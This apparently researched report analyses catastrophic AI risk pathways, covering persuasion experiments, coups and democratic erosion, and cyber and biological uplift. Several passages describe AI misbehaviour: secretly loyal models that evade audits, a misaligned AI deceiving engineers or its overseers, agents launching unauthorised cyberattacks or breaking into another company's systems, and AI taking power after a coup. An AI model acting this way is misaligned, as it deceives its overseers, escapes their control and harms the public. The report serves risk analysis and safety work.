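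The most persuasive combination of methods shifted opinion by an estimated 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at the start. About 30% of the factual claims made with this combination were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The falsehoods may have been a by-product rather than a cause of the persuasiveness, because telling one model to make up information did not make it more persuasive.

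### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people, which the 2025 experiments did not do. It covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants, who did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic. In three of the four experiments, the persuaders argued for positions on British policy.

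| Persuaders | Number | Increase in agreement over the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points |
| AI systems | – | about 12.9 points |

The debaters were skilled and had good reason to try. All had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Some later practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. Even these debaters were still 4.1 points behind the AI they faced in that experiment.

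AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can produce. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, the number of checkable claims in each conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI did no better than the coached debaters. Its lead might be smaller in speech, or wherever people won't read long replies, but these experiments didn't test speech.

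Participants were also poor at spotting false claims. Whether they thought the persuader had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were false.

In the fourth experiment, 2,888 participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Some first talked to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Others talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or had a neutral chat. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over the neutral chat, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

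This is better evidence of influence over behaviour than a change on a rating scale, but giving away a few pence costs very little. A change in opinion is also not enough to show a change in behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work that found the two can be uncorrelated, and that conversations full of facts are less effective at getting people to take political action. A ten-point shift in agreement with a housing policy does not mean that ten in every 100 people would change their vote.

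### How long the effects last

In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, the 2026 team had 2,782 participants rate the same political positions again, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, or about 14% of the original, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

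The lasting effect is plausibly between 0.4 and 3.3 points, so the true share could be anywhere from 3% to 26%. Hackenburg and colleagues tested donations by giving participants a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, and found no detectable effect from either the AI or the canvassers.

Political campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly already use AI to hold text conversations with the public, but these reports do not show how many votes it changes.

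### From a conversation to an election

Suppose 10 million people vote in an election between two candidates, and one candidate's campaign gets 5% of them, or 500,000 people, to talk to its chatbot. If 10% of those people, or 50,000, switch to that candidate, and 40% of the switchers still support her on election day, she gains 20,000 votes, or 0.2% of the total.

Her share of the vote rises by 0.2 points and her opponent's falls by the same amount, so the gap between them changes by 0.4 points. The chatbot therefore decides the election if she would otherwise have lost by fewer than 40,000 votes. If the 20,000 voters would otherwise have stayed at home, the gap changes by only about 0.2 points.

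| Scenario | Voters reached | Share who switch | Share of switches that last | Gain in vote share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 5% | 10% | 40% | 0.2 points |
| Effect fades as it did over five to ten months | 5% | 10% | 14% | 0.07 points |
| More persuasive chatbot | 5% | 16% | 40% | 0.32 points |
| Conversations on the eve of the vote | 5% | 10% | 100% | 0.5 points |
| One voter in 200 talks to it | 0.5% | 10% | 40% | 0.02 points |
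| Half of all voters talk to it | 50% | 10% | 40% | 2 points |

Doubling any of the three factors doubles the gain, so the most important is reach, which could vary the most. Reach differs a hundredfold between the last two rows, while the share of switches that last varies about sevenfold. A campaign can also partly make up for switches that don't last by talking to people just before they vote.

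Some elections are close enough for 0.2 points to decide them. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the US presidency, by 537 votes out of about six million. But in an election that close, bad weather or a confusing ballot paper could change the result too.

### Why mass persuasion may achieve little

Many sceptics accept that AI is persuasive but doubt that enough people will listen. Participants in these experiments were paid survey volunteers, and the typical conversation in the 2026 political experiments lasted 14 minutes. Few voters would spend that long discussing tax policy with a campaign's chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues considered this perhaps the most important limit on their findings. Platforms could also keep out many automated accounts by verifying their users.

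Campaigns already spend heavily trying to change minds, and the effect of each message can be modest. Opponents can use the same tools. In the original example, ten of every 100 voters the chatbot reached switched, for a gain of 0.2 points. If the other candidate's chatbot reaches the same voters and wins back eight of those ten, the gain falls to 0.04 points.

Even if opposing campaigns had equal access to AI, a company that supplied both could favour one by deciding which positions its system will argue for and how well. People might learn to dismiss arguments from AI, although studies so far have found that labelling a message as AI-generated does not make it less persuasive.

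The sceptics have the stronger case on mass persuasion. AI could plausibly change the result of a very close election, but that alone would be far from a catastrophe, and nobody has shown that chatbots can cause a large, lasting shift in a whole population's views. The sceptics' case is weaker against the other two routes, which do not require winning the attention of millions of people.

### A few people with access or authority

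Someone who wants to cause great harm may need to influence only one person, such as an official who can approve a weapon or an employee who can open a secure network. The European Commission code covers attempts to influence "high-stakes decision-makers" as well as large populations. A misaligned AI system might also influence the people who check whether it is safe.

Suppose a company has 200 engineers, each of whom can send new control software to power stations. An AI system contacts all of them, pretending to be a colleague with an urgent problem, and has a 1% chance of fooling each one. If the attempts are independent, it has an 87% chance of fooling at least one. The AI needs to fool only one engineer to succeed, whereas swaying an election usually requires persuading many voters.

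Now suppose the engineers work in 100 fixed pairs, and both members of a pair have to approve any new software. The AI has a 0.01% chance of fooling both members of a given pair, and about a 1% chance of succeeding with at least one pair. Its chance could be lower still, because an engineer who reports a strange message can warn everyone else. The danger depends as much on how an organisation checks decisions as on how persuasive the AI is.

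The persuasion experiments provide little evidence about this route. Participants risked nothing by changing their minds about a policy, whereas an engineer could lose their job for breaking the rules. AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. Experts may therefore be harder targets, although these figures measure AI's advantage over human persuaders, not how well experts resist persuasion. Personal data gave only a small benefit in the experiments, but knowing about someone's debts or grievances might help an attacker more.

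Manipulation is the most plausible of the three routes to sudden, large-scale harm, but this judgement is based on how few people the attacker has to fool rather than on experiments. Manipulation also overlaps with the cyberattack pathway, because tricking an employee is often one step in a cyberattack.

### Dependence through long contact

Hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. They come for help or company, so nobody has to persuade them to start a conversation. Over months, someone might tell an assistant about their marriage, money and worries, and begin to turn to it before anyone else. The assistant, or the company that runs it, could then influence that person in many small ways.

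Suppose half of all voters use one assistant, and it wins over one in every 100 of them to a candidate. The effect doesn't fade, because they keep using the assistant until election day. By the same formula as before, the candidate gains 0.5 points, more than twice as much as in the original example, even though each user is ten times less likely to switch.

None of the experiments tested this. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or make it grow. They also note that their persuaders were strangers, and that messages from people we already know can be unusually effective. Friends and family might therefore be more persuasive than a chatbot, but a chatbot that someone has trusted for years might gain some of the same influence.

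Researchers could detect a crude political bias by asking a popular assistant the same questions from many accounts. Advice that changes gradually and differently for each user would be harder to detect. Of the main pathways, manipulation has the widest potential reach and the least direct evidence, so it is too early to confidently give it a high or low weight.

### Why institutions treat manipulation differently

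The trial version of OpenAI's safety framework tracked persuasion as one of the main risks from advanced AI, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed persuasion in April of that year and tracked only biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

Under the new rules, OpenAI tracks a capability only if it creates a risk that meets five criteria. There must be a plausible route to severe harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the capabilities behind it. The harm must be severe, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also not have been possible without advanced AI, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI stated that persuasion did not meet the criteria, but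 did not say which ones it failed.

A stolen election would probably not meet the severity threshold, because it could happen without killing anyone or causing enough economic damage to qualify. Shevlane and colleagues would count it if it seriously disrupted the political order. Researchers can measure persuasion quite precisely, but they can infer little about the chance of a catastrophe from a ten-point change in opinion.

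OpenAI still addresses persuasion through rules for how its models behave, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It also argued that many of the challenges need society-wide solutions. Deception of individuals now has a smaller role, as part of OpenAI's research category for long-range autonomy, which includes attacks in which an AI system tricks people to reach its goal. Some critics objected to the removal of persuasion, according to Fortune (2025).

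By contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its list of critical capability levels in September 2025. These are the points at which a model may pose a greater risk of severe harm without extra safeguards. The definition in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in certain high-stakes situations. The company tests for this on people. In one study, it measured participants' attitudes and then randomly assigned them to an AI system explicitly instructed to steer them, an AI system without such instructions, or a comparison without AI. It then measured their attitudes and behaviour again.

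In version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind (April 2026) still calls the manipulation level "exploratory" and lists it under misuse, next to cyberattacks and weapons. Misalignment has a separate section, so a model that manipulated its own overseers would not fit neatly under misuse.

The European code gives manipulation the most prominent place, as one of only four risks that companies following the code must always consider for their most advanced models. The other three are cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. European Partnership for Democracy (2025) welcomed the mention of democratic processes but found the wording too abstract to act on, and wanted the code to name specific threats to elections, such as efforts to stop people voting.

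These choices do not show how likely each institution thinks a catastrophe is. OpenAI set a threshold in deaths and dollars, while the European code also protects democracy and fundamental rights, so the two institutions could agree on every probability and still decide differently.

The two approaches now overlap. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices align with the European code and Californian law. By August, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, it was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework, after one of its models broke into another company's systems and a new model approached OpenAI's highest cybersecurity threshold. The reasons OpenAI gave concerned security and oversight, not persuasion.

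## How plausible is it that people use AI to seize or keep political power?

A president, a general or the head of an AI company could use AI to help end a democracy. This pathway is dangerous because of their aims, and an AI system that followed their instructions perfectly would increase the danger.

A ruler needs soldiers to control the streets, officials to collect taxes and workers to keep the electricity on, and all of them can refuse. Chile's armed forces first created a dictatorship and later helped to end it. In 1973 they overthrew President Salvador Allende, ending 46 years of democratic rule. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) recounts that Allende's coalition had gained votes only six months earlier, but he could do little once the military defected. General Augusto Pinochet, who took power in the coup, lost a referendum on his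 rule in 1988. He asked the other commanders for emergency powers, but they refused, and he left the presidency in 1990.

The check worked in South Korea in December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. The soldiers did not remove the lawmakers, who voted 190 to 0 to end martial law less than three hours after he had announced it.

Dictators also depend on party officials, officers and other insiders. In *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, the political scientist José Kaire (2026) explains that a dictator who loses the support of strong elites risks a coup, so he has to keep them satisfied.

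In a hypothetical example, a plotter needs ten commanders, each with an 80% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten obey is 11%. If AI systems that always obey replace seven of them, the chance rises to 51%. The check that human refusal provides therefore weakens well before AI replaces every commander. Real commanders don't decide independently, because they watch each other and tend to join the side they expect to win, so the true odds could be quite different.

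### Three ways to do without supporters

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in detail that sufficiently advanced AI would let a very small group, or even one person, seize power, and that this could happen in an established democracy. Davidson discussed the argument on episode 46 of the podcast AXRP (2025).

In the first mechanism, a head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that follow the leader's orders, including illegal ones. This can happen openly, since the government can justify every purchase by cost or national defence. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also lists loyal automated militaries and bureaucracies among the ways AI could concentrate power, because even dictators currently rely on people who can abandon or overthrow them.

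Hidden loyalties are harder to see. Someone with influence over a model's training makes it serve one person or government, but the model behaves normally in tests. An army or ministry then buys it, believing it serves the institution. If the model also helps train its successors, it can pass the loyalty on.

Researchers have already demonstrated a simple version of secret loyalty in AI models. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper, reports that people can train secret loyalties into open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. These loyalties can escape "black-box" audits, in which testers question a model without examining its internal workings. The paper also mentions a widely used model that consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. That is a real case of undisclosed influence, but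 outsiders noticed it, and slanting an answer is much easier than carrying out a many-step coup undetected.

*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* points out that an attacker needs access to the training data, the training equipment or the finished model to make an AI secretly loyal. A company can protect all three and record every change. This works well against an outside attacker or a single employee, but less well against a chief executive who controls the people doing the checking. A reader of the post questioned whether "loyalty" makes sense for language models, which lack a person's continuity over time, but a plotter needs only a consistent bias in the model's behaviour.

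The third mechanism is exclusive access to the strongest models. AI companies use new systems internally before they release them, so for a while a few people may have abilities that nobody else has. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a hypothetical executive who, with a few trusted researchers, gets unrestricted access to the company's next model and gradually uses it to gain power. They would not need many human conspirators, because millions of copies of the model could plan strategy, find weaknesses in government networks or design weapons. Anyone who stole the model could try the same thing.

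The mechanisms that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe can reinforce each other. For example, an executive with exclusive access to the strongest model could use it to hide a loyalty in the systems that the company sells to the army.

### From an automated army to lasting control

In a hypothetical example of the workforce mechanism, a prime minister governs a country that fears its neighbour. Over six years, with parliament approving every budget, the army replaces most of its infantry with drones and ground robots because they are cheaper and the neighbour is doing the same.

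In one scenario, an early contract requires the machines to follow orders from the head of government but includes no rule about illegal orders. This decision is crucial, though it looks technical. Ministries buy AI for intelligence, payroll and communications on similar terms. Many of the officials who might have leaked or stalled a plan take early retirement.

The prime minister then loses an election and claims fraud. The supreme court rules against her. She orders the machines to close parliament and detain the judges. A human colonel might have asked for the order in writing or called a journalist, but the machines comply within the hour. Two of the remaining human regiments object, but find that her AI systems control their fuel and radios.

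To hold power, a regime must also withstand strikes by workers such as dock and power station staff, which have brought down governments before. Such a strike fails only if AI and robots can keep the ports and the electricity grid running. The regime must then survive the usual causes of collapse, such as a split in the army or a fight over the succession. Machines that worked as intended would not form factions, and the leader could transfer control of them to an heir.

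A sudden seizure of power could succeed with a fairly small automated force, since some past coups needed only a few battalions. Keeping power without popular cooperation is much harder because it also requires automating much of the economy. The prime minister could meet that requirement partly by conventional means, such as paying supporters and intimidating everyone else.

### Gradual entrenchment

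Leaders can also dismantle a democracy slowly while keeping its elections and courts in name. The political scientists Staffan Lindberg and Anna Lührmann call this democratic erosion. According to Pulse-Z, it accounts for about 70% of cases in the current wave of autocratisation, or movement towards authoritarian rule.

| | Sudden seizure | Gradual entrenchment |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Hours to weeks | Years |
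| Method | Force, or the threat of it | Pressure on courts, media and elections, often through legal changes |
| People AI could replace | Soldiers and commanders | Censors, informers and secret police |
| AI required | Reliable military systems in large numbers | Text analysis and face recognition, which states can already buy |

Most documented political uses of AI belong in the right-hand column. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts with apparent links to Chinese government entities. One user had asked for help with a proposal for a system to track the movements of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, and other people considered "high-risk". The request does not show that anyone built the system. In March 2025, Hungary passed a law that let police use facial recognition to identify people at banned Pride events. Tens of thousands of people still marched in Budapest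 that June.

China's government is also shaping the AI industry. Kaire writes that one of Xi Jinping's closest allies leads the commission that oversees science and technology, and that the state promotes AI firms aligned with Xi's priorities while disciplining more independent entrepreneurs. If these firms produce a new elite that owes its success to Xi, he could rely less on the existing one. AI would then weaken a check on his power even without replacing any soldiers. Kaire stresses that nobody yet knows how far this will go.

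Many of the harshest repressive measures don't need AI. Iran cut off the internet nationwide for about 88 days from February 2026. Bianet's *Türkiye internet özgürlüğünde Avrupa’nın son sırasında* (2026) reports that this was the longest such shutdown Freedom House, a US democracy organisation, had recorded. Also in February 2026, Russia's president approved a law that lets the security service order internet providers to disconnect users, according to Voice of America (2026). Pakistan installed censorship technology from a China-based company, and officials blamed the resulting slowdowns on damaged cables and private networks, according to Freedom House (2025). Global declines in internet freedom are therefore poor evidence of AI's effect on repression.

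A shutdown also hurts businesses and the government's own supporters, whereas AI could make repression more selective. If 50 million people each send 20 messages a day and one officer can read 500 a day, reading everything would take two million officers. A language model could read the same billion messages for $5,000 a day, assuming about 50 tokens per message and ten cents per million tokens. Some companies already charge that price for small models. But if the model wrongly flagged one message in a thousand, it would produce a million false alarms a day. The state would still need people to investigate them, unless it was willing to punish on suspicion alone or used AI for the investigations too.

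A government may introduce such a system for good reasons. Samuel Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* describes surveillance that is really needed at first, to stop terrorists from using dangerous AI, but then expands or becomes permanent.

### What history can supply as a base rate

The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, or about seven or eight a year. About half of them (227) succeeded. About two-thirds of the attempts took place in Africa and Latin America, so the worldwide average is a poor estimate of the risk in Germany or Japan.

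Rich, long-established democracies have had almost no successful coups, but the record is too short to rule out a modest risk. Suppose 25 such countries have each gone 70 years without a successful coup, for a total of 1,750 country-years. Even if the true rate were 0.17% per country per year, there would be about a one in 20 chance of seeing none in that time. At that rate, the chance of at least one among the 25 in the next 14 years would be about 45%. The real rate is probably far lower, but the absence of successful coups is not enough on its own to prove it.

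A more basic problem is that the record covers only coups in which soldiers could refuse to take part. It also omits coups that leaders considered but didn't attempt because the army would not have followed. If AI removed the need for soldiers' cooperation, coups could be attempted more often and succeed more often, but counts of past coups can't show by how much. History is more useful for identifying the conditions that have stopped plotters, such as divided command.

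Gradual erosion of democracy is common enough to give a better base rate, though organisations disagree about the current trend. The V-Dem Institute (2026) found that nearly a quarter of countries were becoming more autocratic in 2025, including Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) reports that rights and liberties deteriorated in 54 countries and improved in 35. The Economist Intelligence Unit's *Democracy Index 2025* (2026) instead describes a stabilisation after eight years of decline, with the United States as a glaring exception.

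The measured decline in democracy also depends on how countries are averaged. *Global Challenges to Democracy* notes that V-Dem's average country score for 2023 was back at its 1998 level, while the average weighted by population was back at its 1985 level, largely because of India. Some scholars also question how reliable the measures of backsliding are. A country can count as autocratising while remaining a democracy, so counts of autocratising countries overstate how often democracies end.

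The EIU also finds that full democracies and authoritarian states are both extremely stable. A full democracy is therefore unlikely to collapse in any given year, but the finding suggests that a country that became authoritarian could remain so for a long time, even without AI.

### What forecasters expect by 2040

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have a measured record of accurate short-term forecasts, about the effects of AI. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked how many of the world's ten largest economies the EIU's index would classify as authoritarian in 2040. The index currently classifies China and Russia that way. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert and median superforecaster expect the number to stay at roughly two.

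LEAP also asked for a forecast assuming rapid AI progress, with AI able to match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. In that case, the median expert gives about a 25% chance of four or more authoritarian states in the top ten, and a 5% chance of five or more. Forecasters who expected higher numbers argued that rapid progress would strengthen surveillance, censorship and repression. They also thought it would widen the range of political outcomes, mostly toward less democracy.

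The 25% probability of four or more applies only if progress is rapid. If a forecaster thought rapid progress was 20% likely, that scenario would contribute five percentage points to the overall probability, and slower progress would contribute the rest. Estimating how much risk AI adds would require comparing the 25% with the probability of four or more under slower progress, which cannot be derived from a median of about two.

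The question counts how many of the ten largest economies are authoritarian, whether or not a coup made them so. The Forecasting Research Institute interprets four or more as two of today's eight large democracies becoming authoritarian, but the count could also rise because an authoritarian country's economy grew into the top ten. A country that became only partly authoritarian would not count, because the EIU classes a country as authoritarian only if it scores 4 or below out of 10. Other forecasters do not expect the United States to fall that far. A related forecast listed beside Metaculus' *What fraction of the world's population will live in a democracy in 2040?* (2021) put the US score in 2040 at 7.08. LEAP's number is best read as a serious warning about a fast-moving world, based mainly on concerns about entrenchment.

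### What could stop it

Competition between AI companies makes it harder to use AI to seize power. If several companies have similar models, no executive has exclusive access, and journalists, opposition parties and courts can use AI to uncover a plot. But the public may have only the models that companies have chosen to release, and if AI rapidly improves itself, a lead of a few months could become a very large one. Having similar models also does little to protect people from an automated army if they don't have one themselves.

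Companies can refuse to cooperate with a government, though one firm's refusal may achieve little. In February 2026, Anthropic would not let the US Department of Defense use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The government ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department almost immediately. The episode shows how much the limits on a government's use of AI can depend on contract terms. It does not show that a government can simply buy from one company what another refuses to sell, because OpenAI said its agreement contained similar limits.

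AI companies might themselves become a threat to governments. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US research organisation, surveyed 350 experts (CFR, 2026). Almost 70% expected leading AI companies to be the most powerful nonstate actors by 2035, and 75% expected nonstate actors to gain leverage over the state, though leverage over regulators is far short of control of an army.

Foreign states can impose sanctions or help an opposition in exile, but they can rarely reverse a coup in a powerful country. Rivalry between states also gives governments a reason to automate their armies quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that a cyberattack on an automated force could give the attacker control of it.

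Courts can declare an order illegal, but they need police or soldiers to enforce the ruling. If an AI force obeyed only the leader, such rulings would be unenforceable. An AI force trained to refuse unlawful orders could be a stronger safeguard than human soldiers, who can give in to threats or bribes. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers and governments to set rules in advance on which orders AI systems must refuse, test systems for hidden loyalties and buy critical systems from more than one supplier. These measures are much easier to adopt before anyone has a reason to violate them.

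Slow military adoption is the best reason to doubt a sudden AI coup in the next few years. Armies take years to buy and test equipment, and officers have little reason to make themselves unnecessary. War or an arms race could speed up adoption, and a plotter would need only enough machines to hold a capital city, but armies still depend on people at almost every level. Slow adoption gives much less protection against leaders who entrench themselves gradually, because they can rely on ordinary computers and existing police forces.

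A plotter would also have to trust the AI. Current systems are not reliable enough for that, and a leader who had dismissed the human army would have nobody left to restrain the AI if it disobeyed. A commenter on the online post of *AI-enabled coups* argued that attempting such a coup would therefore make it very easy for a misaligned AI to take power for itself. This risk might deter a careful plotter, but a reckless one could turn a human power grab into an AI takeover, so the two pathways overlap.

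Martin rates worldwide, permanent totalitarianism as low in plausibility and moderate to high in severity. He considers totalitarian states rare and a modest increase in authoritarianism more likely, though he calls his ratings initial intuitions. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 fits his view that the modest increase is more likely. AI-supported repression has begun, while an AI-enabled coup still needs military systems that no army has in sufficient numbers. An estimate that counts only deaths would miss a dictatorship that killed few people, even if it lasted for centuries.

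## How plausible is it that AI enables catastrophic cyberattacks or biological weapons?

Criminals and governments carry out cyberattacks every day, and several governments and a few terrorist groups have tried to build biological weapons. Both dangers exist without AI, so the question is how much AI adds to them. Researchers call this uplift, meaning how much better a person does at a task with AI help than without it.

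Uplift from AI can raise risk by letting unskilled people attempt attacks and by helping skilled groups attack more often or do more damage. In a hypothetical case, 1,000 amateurs each have a 0.01% chance per year of carrying out an attack that kills 1,000 people, and five skilled groups each have a 2% chance per year of carrying out an attack that kills 100,000. If AI makes the amateurs five times as likely to succeed, expected deaths rise by 400 a year. If it makes the skilled groups only one and a half times as likely to succeed, expected deaths rise by 5,000 a year. The main laboratory study of biological uplift tested only novices, so even a reassuring result would leave much of the risk unmeasured.

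An AI system can carry out most of a cyberattack by itself because the target is software. But making a biological weapon usually requires a person to handle living material, so researchers need to test the person and the AI together.

### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models' cyber capabilities by having them attack simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small company's network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take people 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

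A newer version of Mythos Preview finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts in May, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* With only ten attempts per set, a model with a constant 45% success rate could easily finish three times in one set and six in another. But the newer version was also the first model to finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

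AISI also tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, a measure similar to METR's time horizon. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or about 5.9-fold growth a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, used a similar method and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

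These rates are approximate, partly because AISI timed human experts on over a third of its tasks and used estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the newest models complete nearly all of them, so the test can no longer measure how long a task these models can handle.

The latest range result is stronger. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a range with better security and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took control in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. With 12 successes in 12 attempts, GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate in that setting is unlikely to be below about 78%. AISI had predicted that no model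 released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

OpenAI's classification of its models also changed quickly. In the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a model is "High" in cybersecurity if it removes obstacles that limit the scale of attacks. A model can reach the higher "Critical" level by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. In its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI treated the model as High in February 2026, as a precaution. About seven months later, on 1 September, *Path to Astra* named GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI's first Critical model.

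The February decision was precautionary, so the actual gap between the two levels of ability may not be seven months. AISI's December test still supports the Critical classification, because the models received only an objective and had to work out how to achieve it.

### What the simulations leave out

The Last Ones had no active defenders, and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. In a real company, a security team might disconnect an infected computer or cancel stolen passwords. If defenders had a 5% chance of stopping an attacker at each of 32 steps, an attacker who otherwise made no mistakes would finish 19% of the time. But an attacker who attacked ten such companies would have an 88% chance of taking over at least one, so live defence protects any one company better than it protects a whole economy.

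Zero Energy was closer to a real network, but still had no security team. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other differences. AISI ran the models without their usual safeguards, turned off a Windows security feature that worked poorly in the simulation, and left out the cloud services that most organisations rely on. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems from the start, although they had no login details.

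Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cautioned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. The tests are therefore good evidence that AI threatens poorly monitored networks, but much weaker evidence that it threatens organisations with skilled defenders.

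Cost is unlikely to hold attackers back. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, according to Help Net Security. Safeguards on the strongest models may help only until open-weight models catch up, because attackers can remove the restrictions on open-weight models. AISI found that open-weight models trail the leading models in cyber abilities by less than the 6 to 10 months it had measured for 2025 releases.

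### From a break-in to mass harm

In November 2026, a cyberattack disrupted online services at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham said AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack, although investigators had not finished their work. CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement* reports that some services were still offline a week later. The department still made its regular payments.

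The NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026. According to IBTimes UK, the attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, and their AI tools gave them no abilities that ordinary attackers lacked. The tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. AI agents have also begun attacks without authorisation, but those cases are more about whether humans can control AI than about how much AI helps human attackers.

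Serious cyberattacks are common. The NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks in the year to August 2026, 80 of them nationally significant, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. None came close to the million deaths or $100 billion in losses that Saeri and colleagues count as a catastrophe. Even NotPetya, the malware that spread around the world in 2017, caused only about $10 billion in damage, according to a White House estimate.

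Losses have stayed below that level partly because spies usually try to avoid detection and extortionists need a victim who can still pay. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) says AI is unlikely to fundamentally change hostile actors' goals. Organisations can also limit losses by restoring data from backups, and some can work by hand while they repair their systems.

A catastrophic cyberattack would probably have to disable many essential systems at once for weeks. A flaw in software that almost everyone uses, or a break in the encryption that protects banking and government networks, could make this possible. In December 2026, the US National Security Agency called AI companies' discoveries, alongside possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat" to systems that protect key information, according to CBS News. This makes a very large attack more plausible, but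 does not establish how likely one is.

Official forecasts mostly concern events smaller than a catastrophe. The NCSC expects AI-powered attacks on UK critical infrastructure within two years, according to its *Cyber chief*. An attack that closed one water company's office for a day, without endangering the water supply, would fulfil that forecast.

### Novices in a laboratory

The best evidence on how much AI helps novices with laboratory work relevant to biological weapons comes from a randomised trial. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. They gave one group access to the internet and the other access to both the internet and leading AI models without safety filters. For eight weeks in summer 2025, participants worked alone in a laboratory on tasks resembling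 the steps needed to make a virus. The virus they tried to produce is not known to cause disease.

In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) finished all three core tasks, the main outcome, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. With so few successes, the difference could easily be due to chance. The 95% interval for the effect of AI ranges from making success about a quarter as likely to making it about 2.6 times as likely.

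Hong and colleagues then pooled the data from all five tasks in the trial and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This suggests a modest benefit, but zero benefit is well within the interval. They added this analysis because so few people had finished the tasks, so it deserves less confidence than a comparison planned in advance.

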